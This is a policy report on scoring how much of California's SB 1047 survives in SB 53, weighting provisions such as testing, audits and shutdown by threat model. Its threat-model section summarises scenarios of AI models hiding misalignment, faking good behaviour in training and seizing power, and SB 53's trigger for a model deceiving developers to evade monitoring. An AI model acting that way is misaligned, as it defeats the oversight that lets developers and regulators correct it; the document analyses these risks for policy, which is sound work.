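# How the Assumed Threat Model Changes the Value Given to Provisions in AI Laws

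## Laws, provisions, threat models and the retention score

A frontier AI law is a statute that puts safety duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually identify those companies by how much computing power they spend on training. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier AI laws address large harms. In SB 53, these are single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

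California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine state, European and industry texts and finds the same core in each. Developers write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and act to reduce them.

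Bills tend to lose their stricter duties before a governor signs them. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel". Measuring how much weaker it is requires first deciding what each part of the earlier text was worth. A scorer is anyone who makes those decisions and then judges how much of the law survives.

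### Six provisions

A provision is a single duty, right or power that a law creates. Six of them recur in arguments over frontier AI laws, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed, had all six:

- Pre-deployment testing means assessing a model for dangerous capabilities and other risks before its release. SB 1047 would have required it even before a developer put a model to work internally, with records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
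- An independent audit is a check by an outside body that a developer follows its safety rules. SB 1047 called for one every year, with a redacted report for the public and the full one for the Attorney General on request.
- Shutdown capability is a duty to be able to halt a model's training and stop every copy under the developer's control. Developers would have needed it before training began, but it would not have reached copies that thieves or the public already held.
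- Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about serious safety failures within a set time. SB 1047 set 72 hours and counted events short of actual harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned), if they raised the risk of a catastrophe.
- Whistleblower protections are rules that let staff report dangers or violations without retaliation. SB 1047 protected reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and it extended the protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk.
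- Compute reporting is a duty to report large training runs, or to identify customers who rent enough computing power for one. SB 1047 took the customer route: operators of big computing clusters would have had to record who such a customer was, how they paid and what they wanted the machines for.

The list omits the published safety framework, a duty common to all the laws and bills. Adding it as a seventh provision would raise SB 53's score, since lawmakers kept it. The six listed provisions have had mixed success. CSIS reports that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York have dropped the shutdown duty. However, Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that Illinois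 is the only state that requires an outside audit.

### Three threat models

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a catastrophe, and by what steps. People with different threat models can want opposite things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue this in *Position* with an example from alignment research. Work that stops models from inventing facts looks good to somebody who fears incompetent AI, but it may look bad to somebody who fears a takeover, because it makes the AI more competent.

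In a July 2026 essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorted the ways things could go wrong with AI into groups. Three of these groups match the threat models that matter most for scoring laws.

Misuse is the threat model in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the expertise gets expert help from a model that does what its user asks. The group then obtains its materials unnoticed and releases a pathogen. Barak thinks biological weapons may be the kind most limited by information, since many people may already be able to get the materials and equipment.

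Misalignment is the threat model in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and escape human control. Barak retells the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company uses each model to build and align the next one. The fourth model is badly misaligned, hides it, and makes sure its successor is worse. He finds this more realistic than a sudden escape by one model because it needs no abrupt jump in capability. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a related 2022 account by Ajeya Cotra, in which a model fakes good behaviour during training, wins trust and deployment, and seizes power later. In both stories, much of the damage happens inside the developer, possibly before any release. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes their disagreement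 to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

Power concentration is the threat model in which a few people use control of advanced AI to gain power that nobody can check. In Barak's version, a government staffs its agencies with AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after its political opponents. These systems work as their operators intend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also covers such cases, but argues that concentration alone is not yet a catastrophe and that a full account has to explain why the usual means of correction fail. In Barak's scenario, they fail because AI has replaced the officials who might have refused. The findings at the start of SB 53 name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not power concentration.

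Barak has two more families: a shift of world power toward authoritarian states and a "hot mess" in which many smaller failures combine. He guesses that the hot mess is the most likely bad outcome, but a division into three leaves it out.

Many people hold several of these threat models at once, and Barak calls his families "non-mutually-exclusive". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also for power centralization. These are panel averages, so they could also come from separate camps that each fear one risk. Some people do treat the threat models as rivals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of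 differing opinions about AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that the danger is human misuse and not autonomous AI. It describes the underlying disagreement as whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or makes it worse.

### The formula

The retention score turns these judgments into a percentage. The scorer gives every provision in the earlier text a weight, *w*, which is the share of that text's total risk reduction that the scorer credits to the provision, out of 100. Each provision also gets a retained share, *r*, for how much of it survives in the final text, from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). The score is the weighted average:

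R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a bill starts with two provisions, pre-deployment testing and whistleblower protections. Lawmakers remove the testing and leave the whistleblower protections unchanged, so the retained shares are 0 and 1. A scorer who weights testing at 80 and whistleblowing at 20 gets (80 × 0 + 20 × 1) / 100, or 20%. A scorer with the reverse weights gets 80%. The two scorers agree on every fact about the text, but the first will say the law lost most of its value and the second will say it kept most of it.

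R always lies between the lowest and highest retained shares, so two scorers with different threat models can differ by at most the gap between those shares. If lawmakers had weakened both provisions by half, both scorers would have reached 50% regardless of their threat models. If lawmakers had halved testing and left whistleblowing alone, the scores would have been 60% and 90%, a gap of 30 points, compared with the 60-point gap from deleting testing entirely.

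R also does not measure how good the earlier text was. If the original bill would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, a law with a score of 50% lowers it to 9.5%. Someone who thinks the original would have achieved nothing cannot give a score, because there is no risk reduction for the weights to divide.

### Where scorers part ways

Real disagreements are messier than the two-provision case, because weights are only one of four things that scorers can differ over.

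The baseline text is the earlier version with which the scorer compares the final law, and SB 53 has several candidates. The "weaker sequel" verdict is based on a comparison with SB 1047, but a different scorer might start from an earlier draft of SB 53. According to CSIS, a duty to hire outside evaluators was missing from the first draft, added in July 2025 and dropped from the final text. A scorer who starts from the July draft would therefore count the audit duty as lost, while one who starts from the first draft would count no loss on audits. SB 1047 also has more than one version. Audits start in 2028 in a 2024 California Assembly committee analysis, but in 2026 in the bill that passed. In all of these comparisons, a duty that appears only in the final law adds nothing to the score.

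Scorers who agree on the baseline may still disagree about the retained shares. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reportable events changed too. Developers now have to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. But they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. One careful reader could put the retained share at 0.7 and another at 0.3. The threat model can affect this number as well, because somebody who fears deceptive AI has some reason to give a higher share than somebody who fears theft.

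The threat model affects the retention score mainly through the weights. Two people who both fear a biological attack can still disagree about testing, because one expects the tests to find the danger and the other expects them to miss it. Barak takes biological misuse seriously, but he regards restrictions on what models will answer as a way to buy time, because he expects steady advances in openly available models to defeat attempts to block information. A scorer with his views might give such restrictions a modest weight even if misuse were their main worry.

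Some scorers will think that a provision did harm. Barak points out, for example, that restricting access to powerful models may reduce one danger while increasing another, concentration of power. Scorers can give a harmful provision a negative weight, and a law that drops it can then score above 100%. If its weight is −10 and the other weights add up to 110, the total is 100, so a law that drops only that provision scores 110%. Scorers who allow only weights of zero or more can mark a provision as useless but not as harmful.

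The timeline, a person's estimate of when AI capable of catastrophic harm will arrive, has no symbol in the formula but affects the score through the weights. The version of SB 53 in a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis required annual audits starting only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. A scorer who expects the danger in 2028 will see almost no value in that requirement. One who expects it in 2040 will see ten years of practice before the audits matter most, and may think the late start sensible.

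### Adding up provisions that depend on each other

The formula adds provisions up as if each worked alone, which can be a large simplification. In the California Legislature's text of SB 1047, the yearly audit covered compliance with one section of the bill, which also contained the testing, shutdown and incident-reporting duties. Without those duties, an auditor would have had much less to check.

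The whistleblower rules depended on the same section, but less completely. They protected employees who reported a breach of it, and also those who reported an unreasonable risk of catastrophe even if the employer had broken no law. If half the value of the whistleblower rules came from reports of skipped or botched testing, deleting the testing duty would remove that half. The scores in the two-provision example would fall from 20% and 80% to 10% and 40%.

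A provision's weight can also overstate how much its removal matters when another provision overlaps with it. For example, whistleblower reports and mandatory incident reports may bring the same failure to the same authority.

Penalties pose a different scoring problem because they help enforce nearly every provision. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. A scorer who thinks the lower cap makes developers less careful has to lower the retained share of every duty the fine enforces.

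## Comparing the draft with the final law: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Before any weighting, a scorer lists what the earlier text required and judges how much of each item the final text kept. California's case is unusual because SB 1047 and SB 53 are separate bills, so "dilution" here means the loss between one proposal and its successor. SB 53 also lost duties in the more familiar way, through amendments before it reached the governor, so it can be compared with its own earlier drafts too.

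### From one bill to the next

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 passed the Senate 32–1 at its first vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August 2024 and the Senate agreed to it the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied the same strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

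Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, dealt with transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener built much of it into SB 53. Wiener had introduced that bill in January as a much smaller proposal, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). When the Senate passed it 37–0 in May, it was about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Assembly amendments added the published safety frameworks, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote. The Senate accepted those amendments on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*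 (2025) notes.

### Building the list

The safest method is to list each duty in the earlier text, along with who owes it, to whom, by when, and what happens if they fail. Lawmakers often weaken a duty at one of those points without deleting it. The scorer then looks in the final text for provisions that do the same job, whatever they are called. For instance, SB 1047's "safety and security protocol" corresponds to the "frontier AI framework" in SB 53.

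The definition of the people protected by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 11 September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the late amendments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* is a useful account of how the bill narrowed, but it includes contractors among the people the law protects, so summaries can't replace the statute.

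Some parts of SB 1047 fit none of the six provisions. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to its thresholds. It would also have banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. SB 53 has neither the board nor the ban. Listing the ban as a seventh provision with a retained share of 0 would lower every scorer's result. This report instead counts the loss of the ban against testing, because without the ban a bad test result would not block a model's use or release.

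### What survived

The retained shares below are the author's judgements, not figures from either bill or the committee's analyses. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and rerun the formula.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Set assessment before use or release, with a ban on unreasonable risk | Developer follows its own published framework and summarizes the results | 0.5 |
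| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | 0 |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours, including events short of harm | 15 days or 24 hours, mostly after harm | 0.7 |
| Whistleblower protections | Staff, contractors and unpaid advisers | Risk staff only, with stronger remedies spelled out | 0.8 |
| Compute reporting | Cluster operators identify big customers | None | 0 |

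SB 53 kept the testing requirement in a weaker form. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could reasonably cause or enable a critical harm. A senior officer would then have had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days of the model's first use. Under SB 53, a large developer decides for itself which capability thresholds matter and how to assess a model against them. It must record these choices in its framework, follow them, and publish a summary of the results when it releases the model. The committee's September analysis describes this as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk, with no particular standard to meet.

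SB 1047 never names internal deployment, so its testing duty covered it only by implication. Developers would have had to test a model before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, apart from legal compliance. On a plain reading, those purposes include writing the company's software or helping to build the next model.

SB 53 has no such gate. Its public report is due when a developer makes a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company never triggers one. The law covers internal use in two other places. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic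 risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks, and they stay out of public records. Because the clause covers "any" assessment, it requires a developer to pass on only the assessments it has done, and the duty to do them comes only from the developer's own framework.

Giving these provisions half the value seems fair. Large developers must still assess their models, and they now risk a fine if they skip a test they promised in their framework. But they choose the tests, they need not keep records that would let outsiders repeat them, and a bad result no longer bars a release. Developers with no more than $500 million in yearly revenue need only provide a short report on matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

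SB 53 drops the audit duty and requires only disclosure about outside assessment. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its release report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by truthfully reporting that they were not involved. If it does hire evaluators, they test its model, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked the company. Those auditors would have had access to unredacted documents and would have had to list every breach they found and assess the company's internal controls. A score of zero fits the definition of an audit better, since SB 53 doesn't require any outside check, though some scorers might give 0.1 for the disclosure.

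Shutdown capability gets 0 because SB 53 does not require it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to publish the conditions in which they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called the duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The open-source objection was weak by the time the bill passed, because the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. SB 53's frameworks must describe how the developer responds to safety incidents. A careful company will probably include a shutdown plan, but the law does not require one.

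Incident reporting is the hardest part of the comparison to settle. SB 1047 listed four kinds of incident: a model acting without a user's request, the loss or theft of its weights, the critical failure of safety controls, and unauthorized use to cause critical harm. Each counted as soon as it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 also lists four kinds, but only one of them, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, counts before anyone has been harmed. SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only to events that meet one of these definitions, so it does not cover the other near misses that SB 1047 would have caught.

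The final law did improve incident reporting in other ways. The public can also file reports, the state must review every report from a developer, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly anonymized summary. Reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. The share of 0.7 is generous and reflects the working reporting channel, the faster deadline for emergencies and the new deception trigger. A scorer who values incident reports mainly as early warnings should go well below 0.5, because most of what the bill lost was early warnings.

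Whistleblower protections carried over best from SB 1047 to SB 53. Both bills protect reports of danger even where the developer has broken no law, and both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person who reported. SB 53 also protects reports to federal authorities and to colleagues with the power to investigate. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The score is 0.8, with deductions because SB 53 protects a narrower group of staff and requires the danger they report to be "specific and substantial", which is a higher bar.

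SB 53 has no compute reporting provision to credit, and even SB 1047 did not require routine reporting of training runs. It required operators of large clusters to identify their big customers, assess whether each meant to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and give them to the Attorney General on request. The duty applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations, the bill's compute threshold for a covered model, takes about twelve days. A scorer who expected the state to monitor training runs in real time should give the provision less weight, because SB 1047 did not provide for that.

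These shares are based on the duties as written and leave out the change in penalties, which became stricter in some ways and weaker in others. SB 1047's fines were far larger, but they applied only where a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. A developer that skipped its tests without either result would have faced a court order at most. Under SB 53, the same company could be fined up to $1 million, but only if it is a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the law sets no penalty of its own if they don't.

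### Changing the baseline

The baseline for this comparison is SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it. With equal weights, used here only as a placeholder, the six shares average 2.0 / 6, or 33%. A different baseline can give a very different number for the same law.

SB 53's July 2025 draft is the obvious alternative. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis published that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out amendments that Wiener had accepted. The largest would have required developers to be audited starting in 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to students grading their own exams. Wiener also agreed to require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and to notify the Attorney General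 when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds.

By September the audits were gone, and neither the shutdown disclosure nor the threshold notice is in the signed law. The committee attributed that round of narrowing to an effort to meet opponents' concerns. The amendments also did the following:

- raised the revenue line for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
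- took contractors out of the whistleblower rules
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- moved assessments of internal use from public websites to confidential summaries
- replaced the Attorney General's power to update who the law covers with yearly advice from a state department

The 5 September amendments, which included many of these changes, were published about a week before the final votes. One change since July went in the opposite direction, at least on the number of victims. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered that threshold to 50.

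Scoring against the July draft removes two zeros, because that draft had no duty to maintain a shutdown capability and no rules for computing clusters. In the author's judgement, testing keeps its 0.8, since the July draft already let developers write their own protocols and the main loss is detail and publicity. Incident reporting stays at 0.7 because the 15-day deadline did not change but the list of reportable events shrank. Audits stay at 0 and whistleblower protections at 0.8. With equal weights, the score is 2.3 out of 4, or about 58%, which is 25 points higher than the score against SB 1047.

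Measured against the draft from 8 July, a week before the committee added audits, the final law scores 2.3 / 3, or 77%, using the same shares. The committee strengthened the bill in mid-July, and other amendments undid this in September. Using the strengthened draft as the baseline therefore lowers the score by 19 points, although the law that Newsom signed is the same. The gap would be small for a scorer who gives little weight to an audit that starts only in 2030. Still, a sponsor who adds a duty in order to trade it away later will make the final law look more diluted than one who never proposed it.

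The version that the Senate passed in May is the extreme case. Of the six provisions, only whistleblower protections are on the list, so the weights have no effect and the score equals that provision's retained share. If the share is 0.8 again, every scorer gets 80%, whatever they fear most. The bill also gained safety frameworks, incident reports and release reports, but the score doesn't count them.

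SB 1047's June 2024 draft set a later start for audits than the final bill, but from that date a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. The final version dropped the certificate. An earlier text, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, while the final bill required a signed statement that doesn't mention perjury. The June draft also required "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, while the final bill required only "reasonable care". A scorer who takes the June draft as the baseline would probably put testing a little below 0.5.

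New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Accounts of its other provisions differ. The July committee analysis listed independent audits, but the September one left them out of its comparison. Both analyses listed whistleblower protections, which the Future of Privacy Forum says SB 53 has and RAISE lacks. The sources probably describe different versions of the bill. Under the shares from the SB 1047 comparison, a baseline with testing, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections gives 50%, and one with only testing and incident reporting gives 60%.

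| Baseline text | Provisions on the list | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | 6 | 33% |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 2 to 4 | 50–60% |
| SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | 4 | 58% |
| SB 53 before those amendments | 3 | 77% |
| SB 53 as the Senate passed it, May 2025 | 1 | 80% |
| No law | 0 | Undefined |

SB 1047 is the right baseline for measuring how much California gave up, but a poor one for judging whether SB 53 was worth signing. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. The formula doesn't work in that case, because there is no earlier text to divide into weights. The scorer has to judge directly what SB 53 changes compared with what developers would have done anyway.

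Developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. According to the findings at the start of the law, the major companies had made published safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic, which backed the bill, told the committee that it would formalize what Anthropic and many other developers already did. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If that is right, much of SB 53's value over no law is protection against such cuts, and that value depends on how likely the cuts were.

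Other parts of SB 53 were new, since the state had no dedicated channel for AI incidents and received no regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models. Whether the whistleblower protections were needed is disputed. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that existing law already covered whistleblowers, and it largely did for reports of law-breaking. But as Newsom's working group pointed out, a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not break any law. SB 53 closes some of that gap by protecting reports of serious danger and by making it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

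## Weighting provisions when the main worry is misuse

A scorer who mainly fears misuse usually expects the dangerous person to be outside the AI company. A provision then deserves weight if it makes that person less likely to succeed at some step between sending a request to a model and causing harm.

### From a user to an attack

Researchers have worked out the biological case in the most detail. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He leaves out state programmes and weapons such as anthrax, which he thinks need their own analysis. He argues that three technical barriers make lone attacks very unlikely today: identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic, making it in a laboratory, and planning the operation without alerting the police or the companies that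 sell DNA. Future AI systems could help attackers overcome all three.

In his model, Righetti starts with the number of people who have relevant training. He then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Next, he supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make influenza and produces attack plans an expert panel would call satisfactory. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack from 0.15% to 1.0%.

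The 90% range around that second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the model is more useful for identifying where the risk comes from than for estimating its size. The increase comes mainly from many more people having the skill. Righetti also doubled the share of people who would try in a given year, except among those with doctorates in laboratory biology, which adds substantially to the result. In both cases, he used the same share of attackers whom the authorities stop and the same share of attacks that take off. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

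For scoring a law, the path comes down to four steps:

| Step | What the attacker needs | Provisions that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A capable model, through an account, a download, theft or a private training run | Testing, audits, compute reporting |
| Useful help | Answers that the model's safeguards ought to block | Testing, audits, incident reporting |
| Acquisition | DNA, cells and equipment | None directly, though an incident report might alert the authorities |
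| Attack | Release of the pathogen | None |

Cyberattacks follow the same path, but the third step is much shorter because the attacker has little to buy. The model may also carry out the attack itself, in which case a shutdown could stop it at the fourth step.

### Where the six provisions act

Pre-deployment testing ranks first because it happens before an attacker has the model. Once a product is public, the developer has to pick out one dangerous user among millions, while a test before release only has to establish what the model can do. If the test finds a dangerous capability, the developer can add safeguards, restrict the capability to vetted customers, or withhold the model. This ranking treats SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases as part of testing, and much of the provision's value against misuse comes from that ban.

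Independent audits matter mostly because they check the developer's testing. An auditor can find out that a developer skipped a test, ran a weak one, or ignored the results. Auditors who look at a company's internal controls may also notice that the model's weights are poorly protected against theft.

The value of incident reporting depends on how long the attack takes. A biological attacker needs weeks or months of laboratory work after getting the model's help. If a developer reports stolen weights or a failed safeguard within 72 hours, the police, DNA suppliers and other AI companies could have time to act. A hacker may need only hours, so the report could come too late. Reporting also doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the misuse, which could happen if a patient attacker spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts.

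Compute reporting deals with people who avoid the regulated developers. An attacker who can't get help from any commercial model, or a company that wants to skip its tests, could try to train a model without safeguards. Customer records from the operators of large computing clusters would help the state find them. SB 1047's version covered only clusters big enough to train a frontier model in a few weeks, so it would have caught hostile states and well-funded organisations, but not a lone attacker with a rented server. Someone who fears only lone attackers should give it far less than the 20 points it gets below.

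Whistleblower protections rank low when the main worry is misuse because employees rarely see the attacker. They can see their company release a model despite alarming test results, and reporting it then could prevent a great deal of harm. But this helps only when the company has tested the model and management has hidden the results, and an auditor with full access to the records might find the same problem.

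Shutdown capability is weak against misuse because an attacker needs the model only for a while. Turning it off doesn't take back a laboratory procedure that someone has already copied down. For a single suspicious user, closing the account is much less disruptive than shutting down the model. And once a developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, the shutdown duty in SB 1047 doesn't cover the copies outside the developer's control.

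### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, quantified some of these judgements. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

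The institute then asked how the answer would change if language models gained certain capabilities. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some of the other capabilities raised it by similar amounts, and the generalists' answers were close to the experts'. Most participants expected that AI would not do this well on the virology test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

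For the question about safeguards, participants assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% in that case. It fell to 0.4% with two safeguards in place:

- Developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests that it should refuse.
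- The major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen their orders.

Together the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. The 0.4% is a forecast for both combined, so it doesn't show whether either one provides most of the benefit.

Frontier AI laws cover only part of the first safeguard. Testing can show whether a model's protections hold up against jailbreaking, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep their weights private, and SB 1047 wouldn't have either. These laws don't cover the second safeguard at all, although it addresses the acquisition step, where the six provisions do little.

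DNA orders are a good place to intervene because a buyer can turn synthetic DNA into a pathogen with standard laboratory methods and no live sample, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* explains. Careful suppliers compare each order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and, if it matches, check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Screening was largely voluntary in the United States for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how the Biden administration made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, and how a later Trump order emphasized enforcement and wider coverage. The Belfer Center points out that screening requirements still do not cover the whole private market. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for a law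 requiring screening.

A law that applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations would also miss specialized biology models trained with less. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends concentrating on models built or adapted for biological work rather than on all general-purpose models. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls for managed access to biological design tools.

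None of this changes the weights, but it limits what a high score means. A scorer can say that a law kept 60% of its value against misuse and still believe that a short statute on DNA orders would do more good than the entire law.

### The laboratory trial

All these forecasts depend on how much a model helps someone who lacks laboratory skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that there is limited evidence behind warnings about AI-enabled attacks, since no such attack has happened. The best direct evidence is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

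Researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type that is common in laboratories and not known to cause disease. Participants got goals and an inventory of materials, but no instructions.

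Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in an analysis devised afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

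The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. Participants also didn't have to obtain their own materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

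Participants in the trial could use o3, which had reached the score on the virology test at which the median expert in the forecasting study forecast a fivefold rise in risk. But in the laboratory, novices with o3 and several other strong models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people with a search engine. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. If so, a good score on a written test may be a better guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist than to how much it would help a beginner.

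The forecasters changed their minds less than the gap between their forecasts and the results might suggest. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These outbreak forecasts include laboratory accidents, which provisions against misuse would mostly not prevent.

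Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how they would forecast the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, the median risk forecast would be 0.7%. If half the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study. In these forecasts, a tenfold rise in laboratory success only roughly quadruples the risk of an outbreak, presumably because skill is one barrier among several. The respondents expected the AI group's success rate to reach 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts deserve some caution, since the institute's earlier panel predicted AI progress on the virology test years too late.

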